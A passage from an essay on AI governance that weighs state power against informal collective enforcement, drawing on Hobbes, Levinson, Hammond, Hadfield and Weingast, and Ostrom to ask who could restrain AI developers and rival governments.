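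The defence can also point out that a stronger state is dangerous in its own right. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson compares the state to AI and nuclear power in the introduction he circulated with *Personal Morality and Political Justice*, a draft chapter of *Law for Leviathan* (2024). He regards the state as a technology that can do enormous good or catastrophic harm. People can regulate how a government uses its power, choose more carefully who controls that power, keep it from growing, or dismantle a state that already exists. Levinson notes that the United States seriously considered a Treasury proposal to dismantle the German state, so that it could not start another world war, before adopting the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe.

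The Leviathan argument as set out above covers only the danger from AI. A complete version would have to compare that danger with the danger from whoever gets the power to stop AI, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

### Beyond the state's reach

This defence works only for actors whom some state can compel, which excludes the American and Chinese governments. A diamond dealer who shuns a cheat has the New York police to protect him if the cheat turns violent, but a government that retaliates against another has to protect itself. So even if existing states are strong enough when the actors are companies within one country, it doesn't follow that they are strong enough in a race between countries.

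A developer might also outgrow its own government. Hammond's second essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished, describes one way this could begin. He expects AI to spread much faster through companies than through government, and constitutional rights limit what officials may do with it. Suppose somebody builds a nearly perfect lie detector. The American state can't make a suspect testify against himself, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of an employee's face, and the law against compulsory lie detector tests would be very hard to enforce. Hammond concludes that liberal governments will weaken relative to the rest of society, and he fears that once they notice, they will be tempted to impose totalitarian controls.

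A developer might escape its government's control without an army if the government depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 20 by making a safety rule stick. If it would lose 5 by shutting down a developer that broke the rule, its threat to do so is believable. But if the developer's models ran the tax office and the air defences, the government might lose 30 by shutting it down. The developer could then expect the government to give way, even though the law is unchanged and the police are as strong as before.

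No American developer seems to have reached that point by late 2026. Amodei would have little reason to be interested in an antitrust waiver if Anthropic could safely ignore the courts. Rival states are already a problem, while a developer that no state can control is still a prediction. But it would be rash to rely on a defence that might stop working as AI improves.

### Nobody above the sovereign

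Defenders of Leviathan have their own difficulty if people keep rules only when someone stronger makes them. The enforcer also has rules to keep, such as punishing only the guilty and not robbing everyone else, so he would need someone stronger to make him keep them, and that person would need someone stronger still. This chain has to end, and whoever is at the top is either unrestrained or restrained by something other than a superior.

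Hobbes accepted a sovereign above the law because he thought even bad government was better than civil war. Most people who want governments to control AI don't accept such a sovereign. Hammond wants a constrained Leviathan, and Miotti wants governments to forbid superintelligence while leaving other AI work alone. Both proposals need something other than a higher power to keep the government within its limits. If governments can keep rules without a superior, then the claim that nobody can is false.

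Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, argue that the courts expected to restrain a government are themselves part of it and have no money or soldiers of their own. They trace concern about this problem to James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, who told Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated bills of rights, which he called "parchment barriers". Madison hoped to make limits on government self-enforcing by giving the officials of each branch a personal motive to resist the other branches.

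Governments do sometimes keep inconvenient rules. Popular American presidents leave office after two terms, and large states accept having the same number of senators as small ones. Goldsmith and Levinson explain some of this compliance with the same repeated game that explains honest trade. A party in power lets its opponents criticise it because it expects to be in opposition one day. Two groups of citizens may also tacitly agree to rebel if the government violates the rights of either.

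It is hard to tell how much of this obedience is reluctant. The absence of open conflict is as hard to interpret here as the empty courtroom was, because the Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority and may mostly forbid things that powerful people didn't much want to do. Levinson quotes President Obama's chief counter-terrorism adviser as saying that the law had never stopped the administration from doing what it thought best for the country.

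In *What is Law?*, Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2012) use a model to show more exactly how collective punishment can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer. Suppose a seller earns 4 a year from each of two buyers and could gain 5 by cheating one. He values next year's earnings at 0.9 of this year's (*δ* = 0.9). Losing one buyer next year would cost him 3.6, so he cheats if he expects only the cheated buyer to leave. Losing both would cost him 7.2, so he stays honest if he expects them to act together.

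The buyer the seller didn't cheat has to give up a year's trade over somebody else's loss. She does so because if she kept buying from him, the others would conclude that she no longer supported joint boycotts. The seller would then have nothing to fear from cheating her.

The buyers also need to agree on what counts as cheating. Each has her own needs and may see a breach where the other doesn't, so they need a public authority to classify what the seller did, though it doesn't need the power to punish him. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, give the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland as an example. They argue that the authority's rulings have to be public, clear, stable and impartial, because otherwise neither buyer could predict what the other would do. Philosophers usually associate these qualities with the rule of law.

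Hadfield and Weingast suggest replacing the seller with a ruler and the buyers with two groups of citizens. Neither group can resist the ruler alone, but each supports the other because it may need the same help later. The regress then ends below the ruler, with citizens who restrain him by acting together.

Hadfield and Weingast add that the rule of law probably can't last if its only enforcer is a state agency with a monopoly on force, because it also needs the cooperation of ordinary citizens. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, summarises a later paper of theirs as claiming that private ordering produces and sustains the rule of law. If they are right, a lawful state depends on informal order even if the reverse may also be true, so it would be one-sided to treat dependence as a weakness of informal order alone.

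Their model shows that this kind of restraint is possible, but they admit they don't know how to build it where it doesn't exist. One of their historical examples, California before statehood, also had more officials than they imply. More seriously, the model protects only people whose help is needed for punishment. A ruler who fears the merchants and soldiers has no reason to respect the rights of people who can't punish him, much as the gold miners' codes didn't protect Native Californians.

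This limit is troubling for a Leviathan that uses AI. Rulers have always needed clerks, tax collectors and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order. Hammond expects that AI could greatly reduce the number of people in government as officials automate the work of making others comply. Fewer people could then refuse, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. A government that uses AI to control AI might therefore lose some of the restraint that made it safe to trust with the job. A developer that no longer needs most of its researchers might lose some of that restraint too.

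*Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Levinson's book in the Michigan Law Review, argues that Levinson hasn't fully escaped Hobbes either, because he still thinks law works only if it controls what people do, and he confuses the authority of law with the force behind it. This distinction could matter for an agreement about AI, because before one government retaliates against another for cheating, it needs to know whether a particular training run broke the agreement. A body with authority to decide that would be useful even if it couldn't punish anyone, as the Law Speaker was.

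### Why states differ from people

Levinson notes that Hobbes never recommended a global Leviathan, and Hobbes's premises help to explain why. People are dangerous to each other because anyone can kill anyone else, if necessary while the victim is asleep. A state can keep watch at all times, no lone assassin can destroy it, and most small states have no hope of destroying a large one. A government therefore has more warning of an attack and less reason to strike first than a person does, and its subjects can keep farming.

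People who want a world power over AI can still use Hobbes's reasoning. If AI allowed one government to disable another overnight, governments would have the same reasons to fear each other as individuals do in his state of nature. His exception for states depends on how easily they can destroy each other, and weapons can change that. Nuclear weapons have already made it much easier, but they have not led to a world sovereign or a nuclear war between great powers. A few decades without such a war could be luck, however.

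Scholars of international relations disagree about how far governments can restrain each other. Realists, as Goldsmith and Levinson describe them, think that governments pursue power and keep only the agreements that suit them. The realist Hans Morgenthau called international law the weakest possible system of enforcement because it depends on whether the victim is strong enough to respond. Institutionalists reply that governments can cooperate for the same reasons as traders who expect to meet again, and that treaties help by defining cheating and arranging for someone to watch for it. They apply this reasoning to trade and arms control, among other things.

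Realists answer that many treaties require very little. Many of the countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no wish to build nuclear weapons or couldn't have afforded to, so a long list of members doesn't show that the treaty restrained them. The same doubt applies to the American and Chinese hotline for AI incidents.

The United States and China meet part of Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group, since each can hurt and help the other. The definition also requires that each can easily learn what the other has done, and they don't clearly meet that part. Smaller countries could suffer just as badly from an AI disaster but have little to threaten either power with, so an agreement between the two might ignore them. A world sovereign might ignore them too, unless they had some influence over it.

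### The groups that nobody studied

The famous informal orders are also the ones that lasted. Suppose 100 groups of fishers try to limit their catch by informal pressure, and 80 of them fail within ten years. A researcher who then visits the remaining 20 will find a success in every harbour, although informal pressure failed four times out of five. Ostrom drew her list of features from long-lasting arrangements. She also looked at failures, but few people have heard of the Mojave River water users or the mainland lobster gangs that never managed to agree on a trap limit.

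Working states, like working informal orders, are the ones that survived. Hadfield and Weingast mention two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor countries and former communist ones. Hammond contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan to show what people lose when a state is weak, but one could as easily contrast Shasta County with a police state. Comparing typical informal orders with typical states would be fairer, but nobody has a good sample of either.

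*Trade, Power, and Political Economy*, an essay on Edward Stringham's book *Private Governance*, raises the related question of why nearly everyone lives under a state if private ordering is enough for people to cooperate. Perhaps it isn't enough, but states may also have spread because they were better at war. Levinson describes the early state as mainly a technology of warfare. Kings who could tax and conscript their subjects had large armies, and their states displaced feudal lords, cities and other rivals. Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager but changed his mind, partly because he came to think that small self-governing territories would be conquered or would merge to avoid it. On this account, private orders may have settled quarrels over debts or cattle well and still disappeared because they couldn't stop an army.

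Most of the famous groups also dealt with losses that somebody could repay or replace, such as an unpaid debt or a string of lost traps. A success rate that is excellent for such losses can be far too low for larger ones. Suppose members of a group face 1,000 temptations a year and resist 99 per cent of them. If each of the ten breaches costs a neighbour $500, the total is $5,000, which the group can easily bear. If each breach instead has a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent a year and 63 per cent over ten years.

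A state would have to do much better than that to be worth its dangers. Even if it stopped 99.9 per cent of breaches, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be nearly 10 per cent. This is why Bostrom wants surveillance that catches almost everybody, and why the answer depends heavily on how often a breach would lead to disaster.

Of the older groups in the table, the nuclear and chemical companies came closest to this kind of risk, because one bad accident could kill thousands of people. Only the nuclear utilities put much pressure on each other, and a strong regulator backed them.
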